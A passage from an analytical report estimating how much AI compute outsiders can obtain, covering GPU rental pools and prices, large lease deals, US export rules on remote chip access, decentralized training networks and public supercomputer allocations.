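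The $1.70 and $2.35 figures come from SemiAnalysis' survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers, which it checks against actual transactions. EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of the $2.74, $3.53 or $2.95 figures. Some of them may come from Silicon Data or Ornn, which both publish GPU rental indexes, but the published descriptions aren't specific enough to tell. The $2.74 used for conversions in earlier sections is a reasonable market price, but it comes from an unidentified index.

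No comparable dollar price is available for December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026), published on 4 December, gives only percentage changes for spot, one-year and two-year rentals in May and November.

### How much capacity is uncommitted

The uncommitted pool is the rentable capacity that is neither under contract nor reserved for its owner's use. Nobody seems to have published a count, and the sources in this section can only put bounds on its size. The calculation below is for the end of 2025.

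This estimate starts with the earlier ranges for the world's running chips and the five labs' use, then subtracts the chips that Google and Meta used for search, advertising and other products. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google's internal operations outside DeepMind used about 0.7 million H100e, and Meta's recommender systems and other work used about 0.8 million. The total is around 1.6 million, or perhaps 1.3 million if chips take longer to install.

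This leaves 5.1 to 8.3 million H100e. Some of that belongs to Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese technology companies, governments and businesses that use the chips themselves, and the rest is for rent. There is no good public figure for the split. The table assumes that 30% to 60% was for rent and that customers had contracts for 80% to 98% of the rentable part.

| Step | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
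|---|---|---|
| Running worldwide, end of 2025 | 12 million | 16 million |
| Used by the five frontier labs | −5.6 million | −6.1 million |
| Google's and Meta's other internal use | −1.3 million | −1.6 million |
| Remainder | 5.1 million | 8.3 million |
| For rent (30% or 60% of the remainder) | 1.5 million | 5.0 million |
| Not under contract (2% or 20% of that) | 30,000 | 1.0 million |

The geometric mean of the two cases, about 170,000 H100e, is a convenient central figure, but the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Most of the range comes from the two assumed percentages. The low case applies CoreWeave's contracted share to the whole market, which probably makes it too low. The high case implies on-demand and spot revenue of about $24 billion a year at $2.74 an hour, nearly five times CoreWeave's entire 2025 revenue, which seems too high.

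Most of these chips would have been busy, because the pool includes on-demand chips already rented by the hour. If 95% of the 170,000 H100e were in use, about 8,500 would be free, or an average of 250 for each of the 34 providers with advertised rates in October 2026. That is at least plausible, and it fits the shortage in March, when half the providers SemiAnalysis asked couldn't supply 64 chips. However, advertised rates don't show how many chips each provider has available, so live listings are a weak check on this estimate.

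The pool's size in late 2026 is even less certain. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in 2026 and the uncommitted share didn't change, the central estimate would be around 500,000 H100e. But that share may have fallen, because CoreWeave's backlog doubled in nine months and the labs were taking short-term capacity as well as long-term. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-notice compute would have covered an average of about 830,000 H100e over the third quarter, or 410,000 at twice that price.

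One lab may therefore have been renting several times as much capacity at short notice as the central estimate for the whole pool at the end of 2025. This could be partly because Anthropic's total includes deals for entire sites, such as its rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Such capacity never appears on a price list, and a buyer without billions of dollars to spend or an existing relationship with the owner would be unlikely to hear about it before someone else rented it.

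## How much a single outside buyer can rent

The central estimate of the uncommitted pool at the end of 2025 was about 170,000 H100e, but no single outside buyer could have rented most of it. The limit depends on the buyer. Someone who has just opened a cloud account may not be able to start a single GPU server, while a company that can sign billion-dollar contracts can get tens of thousands of chips.

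### Account quotas and bookable blocks

Cloud companies give each account a quota that caps how much hardware it can run at once. A quota doesn't reserve chips, so a customer can have permission to rent 100 servers and still find none available. In 2025, Amazon's default quota for the server family that includes its H100 machines was zero, so new customers had to request an increase. Amazon counts this quota in virtual processors. A server with eight H100s has 192, so a customer who wanted 64 servers needed a quota of 12,288.

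Quotas protect the customer from accidental bills and the provider from unpaid ones. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a customer who ran 512 H100s for a week and didn't pay would leave a bill of about $236,000.

The largest cluster a customer can book without negotiating is probably a short reservation. Amazon sells these online as prepaid Capacity Blocks. In 2025, one block could contain up to 64 servers, or 512 H100s, for up to 182 days. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, a block of that size and length would cost about $6.1 million. Amazon puts a block's servers close together on a fast network, so they can train one model. Other providers set different limits, and customers can rent the maximum only if enough chips are in stock.

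A buyer can get more chips by splitting an order among providers, but only as several clusters with slow links between them. When SemiAnalysis searched during the 2026 shortage, half the providers couldn't supply 64 H100s or H200s. If half of the 34 providers that advertised H100 rates in October could each supply 64, a buyer could get about 1,100 H100s by signing 17 contracts, enough for hundreds of small experiments.

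### Credit and the price of a large order

Anything much larger requires a negotiated contract, and the provider cares about the buyer's finances as much as its technical needs. Ten thousand H100s for a year cost about $240 million at $2.74 an hour. If the provider asks for the usual 25% in advance, the buyer has to pay $60 million before running any jobs, and the provider has to trust the buyer to pay the other $180 million.

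Even Anthropic has relied on other companies' credit. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic. A company created for the purpose buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

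Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the investors who get the higher rate are also repaid last. Those investors were still willing to lend billions against Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. A startup or university without Anthropic's revenue would struggle to get the same terms.

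Small companies can borrow on this scale if they have the right tenant. Five project companies raised $15.2 billion to build data centers that Fluidstack, a neocloud, will lease for Anthropic's use. Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. The money was available because a frontier lab was going to use the buildings, so this kind of financing doesn't help a buyer who wants the capacity for itself.

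A large order also raises the price. New data centers take a long time to build, so in the short run supply is nearly fixed and the buyer has to outbid other customers. A rough formula is:

price rise ≈ buyer's share of available supply ÷ price elasticity of demand

Elasticity here means the percentage by which other customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. An order for 17,000 H100e out of a pool of 170,000 would raise the price by about 10% if the elasticity were 1, and by about 20% if it were 0.5. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate, though the elasticity was probably low during the 2026 shortage. The formula works better for negotiated contracts than for on-demand rental, where posted prices change slowly.

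The labs' own orders probably raised prices in early 2026, since Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the increase.

### Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e according to Epoch AI, and part of Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments total nearly $45 billion over the three years (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

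Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's commitment at any moment is about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion, rather than the full $45 billion. This is much more flexible than an ordinary take-or-pay contract, but it also means SpaceX could take back the chips while Anthropic was in the middle of a large project.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic overpaid, because the amount of compute it is getting at Colossus 2 isn't public. If the whole $15 billion a year were for 300,000 H100e, the price would be $5.71 per H100e-hour, about twice the going rate of $2.74 for an H100. At the going rate, $15 billion would cover about 625,000 H100e, so the price would be ordinary if Anthropic were also getting around 325,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

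The deal shows that a block nearly twice the size of the estimated uncommitted pool can change hands in a few weeks, but not that an outsider could have rented it. The rent was about a third of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $45 billion a year. A government or a very rich company could have afforded that, but it is not known whether SpaceX would have accepted one as a customer. SpaceX describes its offer to third parties as "select compute capacity", and its two known large compute customers are Anthropic and Google.

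### The largest buyers outside the five labs

Buyers outside the five labs have made smaller deals, except for the hyperscalers, which often rent on the labs' behalf. The table lists some of the largest of these deals that are public, and one by a startup for comparison.

| Buyer | Deal | Approximate size (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Planned use of about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, reported in March 2026 | 91,000 |
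| Jane Street, a trading firm | Contract with CoreWeave worth about $6 billion, April 2026 | 50,000 |
| Mistral, a French AI developer | 18,000 Blackwell chips for a site in France, announced in June 2025 | 46,000 |
| Tencent | Most of a 15,000-chip Blackwell order in Japan, reported in December 2025 | Up to 38,000 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai startup | About 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, reported in November 2025 | 5,800 |

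The conversions count each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e. The Jane Street figure is the weakest, because it assumes a five-year contract at $2.74 per H100e-hour. Mistral's chips are for a service it both runs and sells to others, so its case is partly a purchase and partly a rental. Some of these deals are still plans.

The largest deal here is less than a third the size of Colossus 1. A company outside the five labs that can commit billions of dollars can therefore probably rent at most 50,000 to 100,000 H100e, while a few thousand is more realistic for a well-funded startup. The list may well miss larger deals, since private companies don't have to disclose their cloud contracts.

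Chinese companies fill three of the five rows because US export controls keep them from buying the best chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* reports that May 2026 guidance confirmed the license requirement also covers sales to their subsidiaries abroad. Renting from a foreign company was the main legal way around the controls. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's data center capacity at 32% to 63%, a range too wide to establish much more than that the share is large.

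### The US rule on remote access

Renting advanced chips became much harder for Chinese companies on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires suppliers to get a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will be used in a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies when a company's ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

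"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which matches the equivalence in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 790 million TPP to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The threshold is therefore:

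12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For GB200s, the limit is about 300 chips, slightly more than four racks of 72. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the count combines chips across linked data centers, meaning sites that share work over a network as one. An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's cluster over several connected buildings.

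Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. That is a fair description of the buildings, since 760 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, but small renters are less affected. A Chinese university that rented 512 H100s would be under the limit by itself, although the site could exceed it if other Chinese customers' chips count toward the same total.

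Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The office will review applications case by case and exempts recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The rule's other main part requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

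Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) recounts a Reuters story, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were contacting data center operators about reserving capacity a week before the rule took effect.

Chip sellers have since gone further than the law, and now refuse to supply neoclouds that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's sources (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia had previously let customers rent up to half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). If those contracts averaged three years at $2.74 per H100e-hour, they would have covered about 175,000 H100e.

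Some of this capacity may go to other outside buyers. Thousands of B300s have gone on sale, and their rental price has fallen about 7% in a month. The chief executive of Liquid Compute describes Asian operators trying to broker their capacity into the US (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). An American or European startup might therefore find a large block more easily in December 2026 than in the spring, although one month of falling prices is weak evidence.

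The rule leaves Chinese developers other routes to compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of that gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were shipped, and ordinary servers fall under the same customs code. But the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, is hard to explain without AI chips. At 688 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e, spread over an unknown number of buyers. If the estimate is even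 half right, Chinese developers as a group have obtained far more compute through smuggling than through any rental in the table.

### Building instead of renting

An outsider with enough money could also build a data center. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost at about $38 billion for one gigawatt. Anthropic's financing suggests a somewhat higher figure. It includes $34.5 billion of debt for TPU systems totaling a little over a gigawatt, and $15.2 billion for buildings totaling 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The total is up to $45 billion per gigawatt, though the two estimates may measure gigawatts differently or assume different chips.

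At $38 billion per gigawatt, 10,000 H100e of GB200s, which need 8.3 megawatts, would cost about $315 million. Renting the same capacity at $2.74 per H100e-hour would cost $240 million a year. Owning would become cheaper than renting after about 16 months, or somewhat later with electricity and staff included.

Few outsiders can use this advantage. They would need the whole sum at the start instead of a $60 million deposit, and they would probably pay more per chip than a company ordering a gigawatt. They would also bear the loss when newer chips pushed prices down. Having the money wouldn't let them build quickly either, because a site needs a grid connection, permits and a builder. Anthropic's partners dealt with this by using developers that already controlled sites with power. For a research project lasting a year or less, renting is nearly always the better choice.

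### Buying tokens from a lab

The cheapest way to benefit from a lab's cluster is to pay for its models through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used about $600 of tokens a day at API prices in August 2026. An outsider could buy the same amount for about $219,000 a year, without a GPU quota or a five-year contract. Large customers still face limits on how fast they can send requests, and the lab may not sell its strongest models.

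But tokens give the buyer the use of a finished model, while the lab controls the chips that run it. To train a new model from scratch, test a different architecture or run an experiment that the API doesn't offer, the outsider still has to rent GPUs. It is much easier for a small group to match a lab researcher's token budget than to match the compute that the lab provides for that researcher's experiments.

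## GPU marketplaces and decentralized networks

Outsiders can also rent GPUs from people and small companies with a few spare machines. Online marketplaces and blockchain networks match these owners with renters, and several projects have trained language models on computers connected over the internet. These marketplaces and networks have few barriers to entry, but their capacity is tiny compared with a lab's research fleet.

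### How the matching works

Vast.ai, which launched in 2017, is a typical marketplace. Owners, called hosts, connect their machines and set their own prices. Renters filter the listings by GPU model, memory and price, and pay by the second. They need only $5 of credit to start and don't have to talk to a salesperson. Some hosts are data centers. *The Supply Side*, an unofficial study of Vast.ai, describes others as hobbyists who list one to four gaming cards when they aren't using them. *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) mentions clusters in owners' garages.

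Token-based networks such as Akash and io.net also match owners with renters, but a blockchain handles the payments. Basis Desk's *Tokenized GPU Compute Markets, Explained* (2026), an AI-generated explainer, describes the usual design. A program on the blockchain holds the customer's money in escrow. Owners earn the network's tokens, and they can lose a deposit if their machines go offline or return wrong results, a penalty called slashing.

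Bittensor uses its token to pay for AI work on "subnets", each with its own task. On Subnet 3, where the company Covenant AI trained a language model, a validator measured how much each participant's contribution reduced the model's errors. The contribution had to reduce errors more on the participant's assigned data than on random data, which made it harder to copy someone else's work.

Prime Intellect and Nous Research have organized training runs of their own, in which only approved participants could contribute machines.

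### Listed, online and rented

Vast.ai's home page, *Rent GPUs*, advertises more than 20,000 GPUs of at least 68 types, but doesn't show how many of each type there are or how many are available to rent. Vast.ai tracks supply, demand and rentals separately, and its documentation, *GPU Market Metrics*, explains how to separate data-center machines from community ones. Only hosts can see this data.

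The compute available on a GPU marketplace or network depends heavily on its mix of chips. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, at about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a third of an H100's speed. The older RTX 3090 runs at about a seventh of an H100's speed.

| Assumed mix of 20,000 GPUs | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| All RTX 3090s | 2,900 |
| 90% RTX 4090s, 10% H100s | 8,000 |
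| Half RTX 4090s, half H100s | 13,300 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, though nothing public confirms it. On that estimate, all the compute on Vast.ai would equal about 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025. If hosts had already rented out three-quarters of it, 2,000 H100e would be free. No outside audit of Akash's or io.net's GPU counts seems to be public, so those counts are not included here.

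A machine can count as registered on a network from the day its owner signs up, but it is online only while connected and rented only while a customer is paying for it. Token rewards can widen the gap between registered and rented machines if owners earn the tokens without having customers.

Two training projects published enough data to show how large these gaps get. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained mostly on consumer GPUs in May and June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, but only about 61 were connected at once, partly because Pluralis capped contributors at 60 and turned away two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join.

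*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, Covenant AI's model on Bittensor. Each participant needed at least eight B200s. At least 70 took part at some point, 24.4 were active on average, and the validator accepted contributions from an average of 16.9. Assuming eight B200s per participant and counting each as 2.5 H100e, these participant counts correspond to about 1,400, 490 and 340 H100e, respectively.

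Even the lowest of those figures is large compared with the Pluralis-8B run. Its GPUs, including Pluralis's own, had a combined 16-bit speed of 39,749 teraFLOP per second, equal to 40 H100s. Only Pluralis's machines handled the first and last parts of the model. They provided at least 30% of the combined speed, so outsiders contributed the equivalent of fewer than 28 H100s.

### What a slow link does to training

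In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the machines average their gradients, which are the changes each one's text suggests for the model's parameters. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so the time to send it once is:

time = parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed

A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 320 billion bits, or 40 gigabytes, at 32 bits per number. The 60 megabits per second in the table is a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

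| Link | Speed | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 89 minutes | 17 years |
| H100 to the rest of its cluster | 400 gigabits per second | 0.8 seconds | 22 hours |
| H100 to others in its server | 3,600 gigabits per second | 0.09 seconds | 2.5 hours |

Real exchanges can take up to twice as long, because each machine also has to receive the average. Frontier models have far more than 10 billion parameters, and a training run over thousands of home connections would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

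### Communicating less often

Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, without contacting the others. The groups then compare their current parameters with the ones they started from and average the differences:

average change = sum over groups of (starting parameters − current parameters) ÷ number of groups

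A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every group resumes training from the updated version. If the groups exchange data every 100 steps and use 8 bits per number instead of 32, the upload time in the example falls from 17 years to about 15 days. Prime Intellect used both settings to train INTELLECT-1.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

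Later methods reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which is 146 times less data than sending every change in 32 bits. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly different after each exchange, so machines spend less time waiting.

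Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), doesn't require groups to keep pace with each other. A central program combines the updates that have arrived and moves on without the slow or broken groups. In simulations with eight data centers, this needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training (Douillard, 2026). Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

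Those links are at least 30 times faster than a home upload, so the experiment is better evidence of what companies with several data centers can do than of what volunteers can do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the two cases separately for this reason. Labs can use the same methods at a far larger scale, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites.

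It is also doubtful that Covenant AI's participants had ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, with 70 seconds of communication for each 20-minute block of computation. But a compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading 16 others would take more than eight minutes. The reported time makes more sense if the limits were in megabytes, which would mean download links of about 4 gigabits per second.

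Pluralis instead split the model itself, so a gaming card had to hold only a few layers. Each card passed its results to the next, and compressing them about 100-fold reduced a transfer from 671 megabits to around 7. The contributors' median download speed was 703 megabits per second. For a typical batch, communication took 139 milliseconds and computation took 276. The run got 63% as much training out of each unit of rated computing speed as a centralized H100 cluster would have.

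### The largest runs

The usual estimate of a training run's compute is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. The table uses this estimate for every run except Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the total.

| Model | Organizer | Period | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
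| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Announced March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than were used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Covenant-72B is within that range, and frontier runs have probably grown since Grok 4, so the gap may be wider now. Covenant-72B's base model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 scored 65.6%. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

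An outsider could have matched these runs by renting GPUs. The Pluralis-8B run did about as much training as 25 H100s in one cluster would have done in 40 days. Renting those H100s would cost roughly $67,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Covenant-72B's token count and pace imply about 80 days of training. Renting for 80 days the 340 H100e that produced its accepted contributions would cost about $1.8 million. Amazon's largest Capacity Block in 2025 would have been big enough for either run.

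Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, looks too high. The estimate is 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But in each round of about 21 minutes, the average participant processed 30 batches of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With an average of 16.9 participants, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center. Epoch AI's forecasts seem to start from a figure close to this lower one.

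Those forecasts depend on decentralized projects continuing to attract more machines. The largest decentralized runs grew about 20× a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 5× for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held, which Epoch AI doubts. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is similar to the original GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin miners earn far more than any AI training network pays its participants.

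Growth in 2026 has probably been slower than 20×, since neither of the two 2026 runs in the table exceeded the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reported in April that Subnet 3 was planning a much larger model after Covenant AI left the network. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to its earlier models, on a centralized cluster.

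### Work that suits scattered chips

Slow links matter much less for inference, provided the whole model fits on one machine, because a request and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text. They become a problem again when one model is split across several homes, because the machines have to exchange data for every token. Petals, a volunteer network that splits models this way, reports at most 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B in *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*. That is usable for a chatbot but slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens.

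Reinforcement learning is also a reasonable fit, because much of the work is inference. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate attempts at problems while a smaller set of chips updated the model. Generating attempts used four times as much compute as training. The machines generating attempts could use a model a few updates old, so they didn't have to wait for each new version. Downloading a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes about 12 minutes at the median speed of Pluralis's contributors.

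Small, independent experiments suit these networks best. If Vast.ai had 2,000 H100e free, it could host about 1,200 experiments a day of the size used in *TasteVal*, each taking 40 H100-hours. In practice the number would be lower, because some machines would disconnect before the work was done. Many experiments written for an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, would also need changes to run on an RTX 4090, which has 24, or wouldn't run at all.

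## National research supercomputers and academic allocations

A research group that can't afford to rent GPUs can apply for time on a public supercomputer, and the time is usually free. The TOP500, the best-known list of supercomputers, ranks them by 64-bit speed, which is a poor guide to how useful they are for AI. H100e is therefore a better basis for comparing these machines with a lab's fleet.

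### The largest public machines in H100e

According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.809 exaflops with 11,340,000 cores. Each of its AMD MI300A chips has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics cores, which gives the number of chips:

11,340,000 ÷ (24 + 228) = 45,000

AMD rates the MI300A at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. El Capitan's 45,000 MI300As are therefore equivalent to 45,000 × 1,961 ÷ 1,979, or about 44,600, H100s.

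Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 63,744 of Intel's Max GPUs. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils Xeon CPU Max And Data Center GPU Max* gives the chip's 8-bit speed as 1,678 trillion operations per second, so the sum is:

63,744 × 1,678 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 54,000 H100e

Aurora is slower than El Capitan at 64-bit precision but about a fifth larger by this measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* nevertheless named El Capitan the largest public AI supercomputer in March 2025. The study may have used a lower speed for Aurora's Intel chips or counted fewer of them.

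Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranks third in the world at 64 bits but is far smaller when measured at 8 bits. Each of its roughly 38,400 MI250X chips does only 383 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the whole machine equals about 7,400 H100e. The MI250X is equally fast at 16 bits, while an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, so for 16-bit training Frontier equals about 14,900 H100s.

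JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in England use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU that has the same 8-bit performance rating as the H100, so each GH200 counts as one H100e.

| Machine | Operator | AI chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | 63,744 Intel Max | 54,000 | Running, open to applicants worldwide |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44,600 | Running, mainly for nuclear weapons work |
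| JUPITER | Jülich research center | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | Running, open to European applicants |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | about 38,400 AMD MI250X | 7,400 | Running, open to applicants worldwide |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | Running, open to UK applicants |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,300 | Due in the first half of 2026 |
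| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 253,000 | No date announced |

The five running machines total about 135,000 H100e, which is less than a sixth of OpenAI's estimated R&D compute at the end of 2025 and less than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the TOP500 list but isn't in the table. It reached 2.198 exaflops in June 2026 using 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, for a total of 13,789,440 cores. It appears to have no GPUs or other AI accelerators, so there is no sensible way to express its performance in H100e. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading systems were the same in November as in June.

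### New machines built with companies

The two newest Argonne systems come from a partnership between the US Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* calls Solstice the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. If each Blackwell GPU is worth 2.53 H100e, as a GB200 is, Solstice would have nearly twice the capacity of the five running machines combined.

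It isn't clear how much of Solstice's computing time researchers will get. *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from ALCF, the facility that runs Aurora, describes a joint effort rather than an ordinary government purchase. The announcements didn't specify who would pay for Solstice or how the partners would divide its time. Equinox was due by the middle of 2026, but it isn't among November's ten fastest machines. That is only weak evidence of a delay, because operators choose whether to submit results and Blackwell chips are built for low-precision work.

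Oak Ridge has a similar arrangement with AMD. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* mentions a new supercomputer and an AI cluster there. The supercomputer, Discovery, will succeed Frontier but is still years away. The cluster, Lux, uses AMD's MI355X, but its chip count doesn't seem to be public. By AMD's ratings, an MI355X equals 2.54 H100e, so about 2,900 of them would match all of Frontier at 8 bits.

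### Who can apply

The best-documented program is INCITE, through which the Energy Department gives out 60% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, an older Argonne machine with Nvidia A100s. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, says any researcher or organization in the world may apply. The 2026 awards include projects led by JPMorgan Chase on quantum algorithms, GE Aerospace on jet engines and Type One Energy on fusion reactors.

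INCITE takes about four months to select projects. Panels of outside scientists judge the research, and the computing facilities check whether each team's software can run well on a machine that large. For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals and accepted 75. Applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours (a node-hour is one server for one hour), and INCITE awarded about 70 million. A tenth of the time goes to researchers within ten years of their doctorate.

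The calendar is slow by the standards of an AI lab. OpenAI's research leaders re-rank their projects every one or two months. ALCF accepted proposals for 2026 from 11 April to 16 June 2025, the Energy Department planned to announce the winners in November, and they got access in 2026. A project conceived in July 2025 had to wait until 2027, unless it could use one of the smaller programs that share the remaining 40% of the time.

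European researchers apply to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing organization, which helped pay for JUPITER. Academic teams apply through peer-reviewed calls, usually for a year of access. EuroHPC also runs "AI factories", which serve small companies, startups and researchers, according to interface, a European technology think tank. Under the terms EuroHPC published in 2025, a company could get 5,000 GPU-hours to test a machine, or up to 50,000 through a "fast lane" that takes days. Larger requests need a fuller review.

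In Britain, researchers get time on Isambard-AI through the government's AI Research Resource, which holds separate calls for projects of different sizes. In 2025, the entry-level route offered UK researchers and small companies roughly 10,000 GPU-hours over three months.

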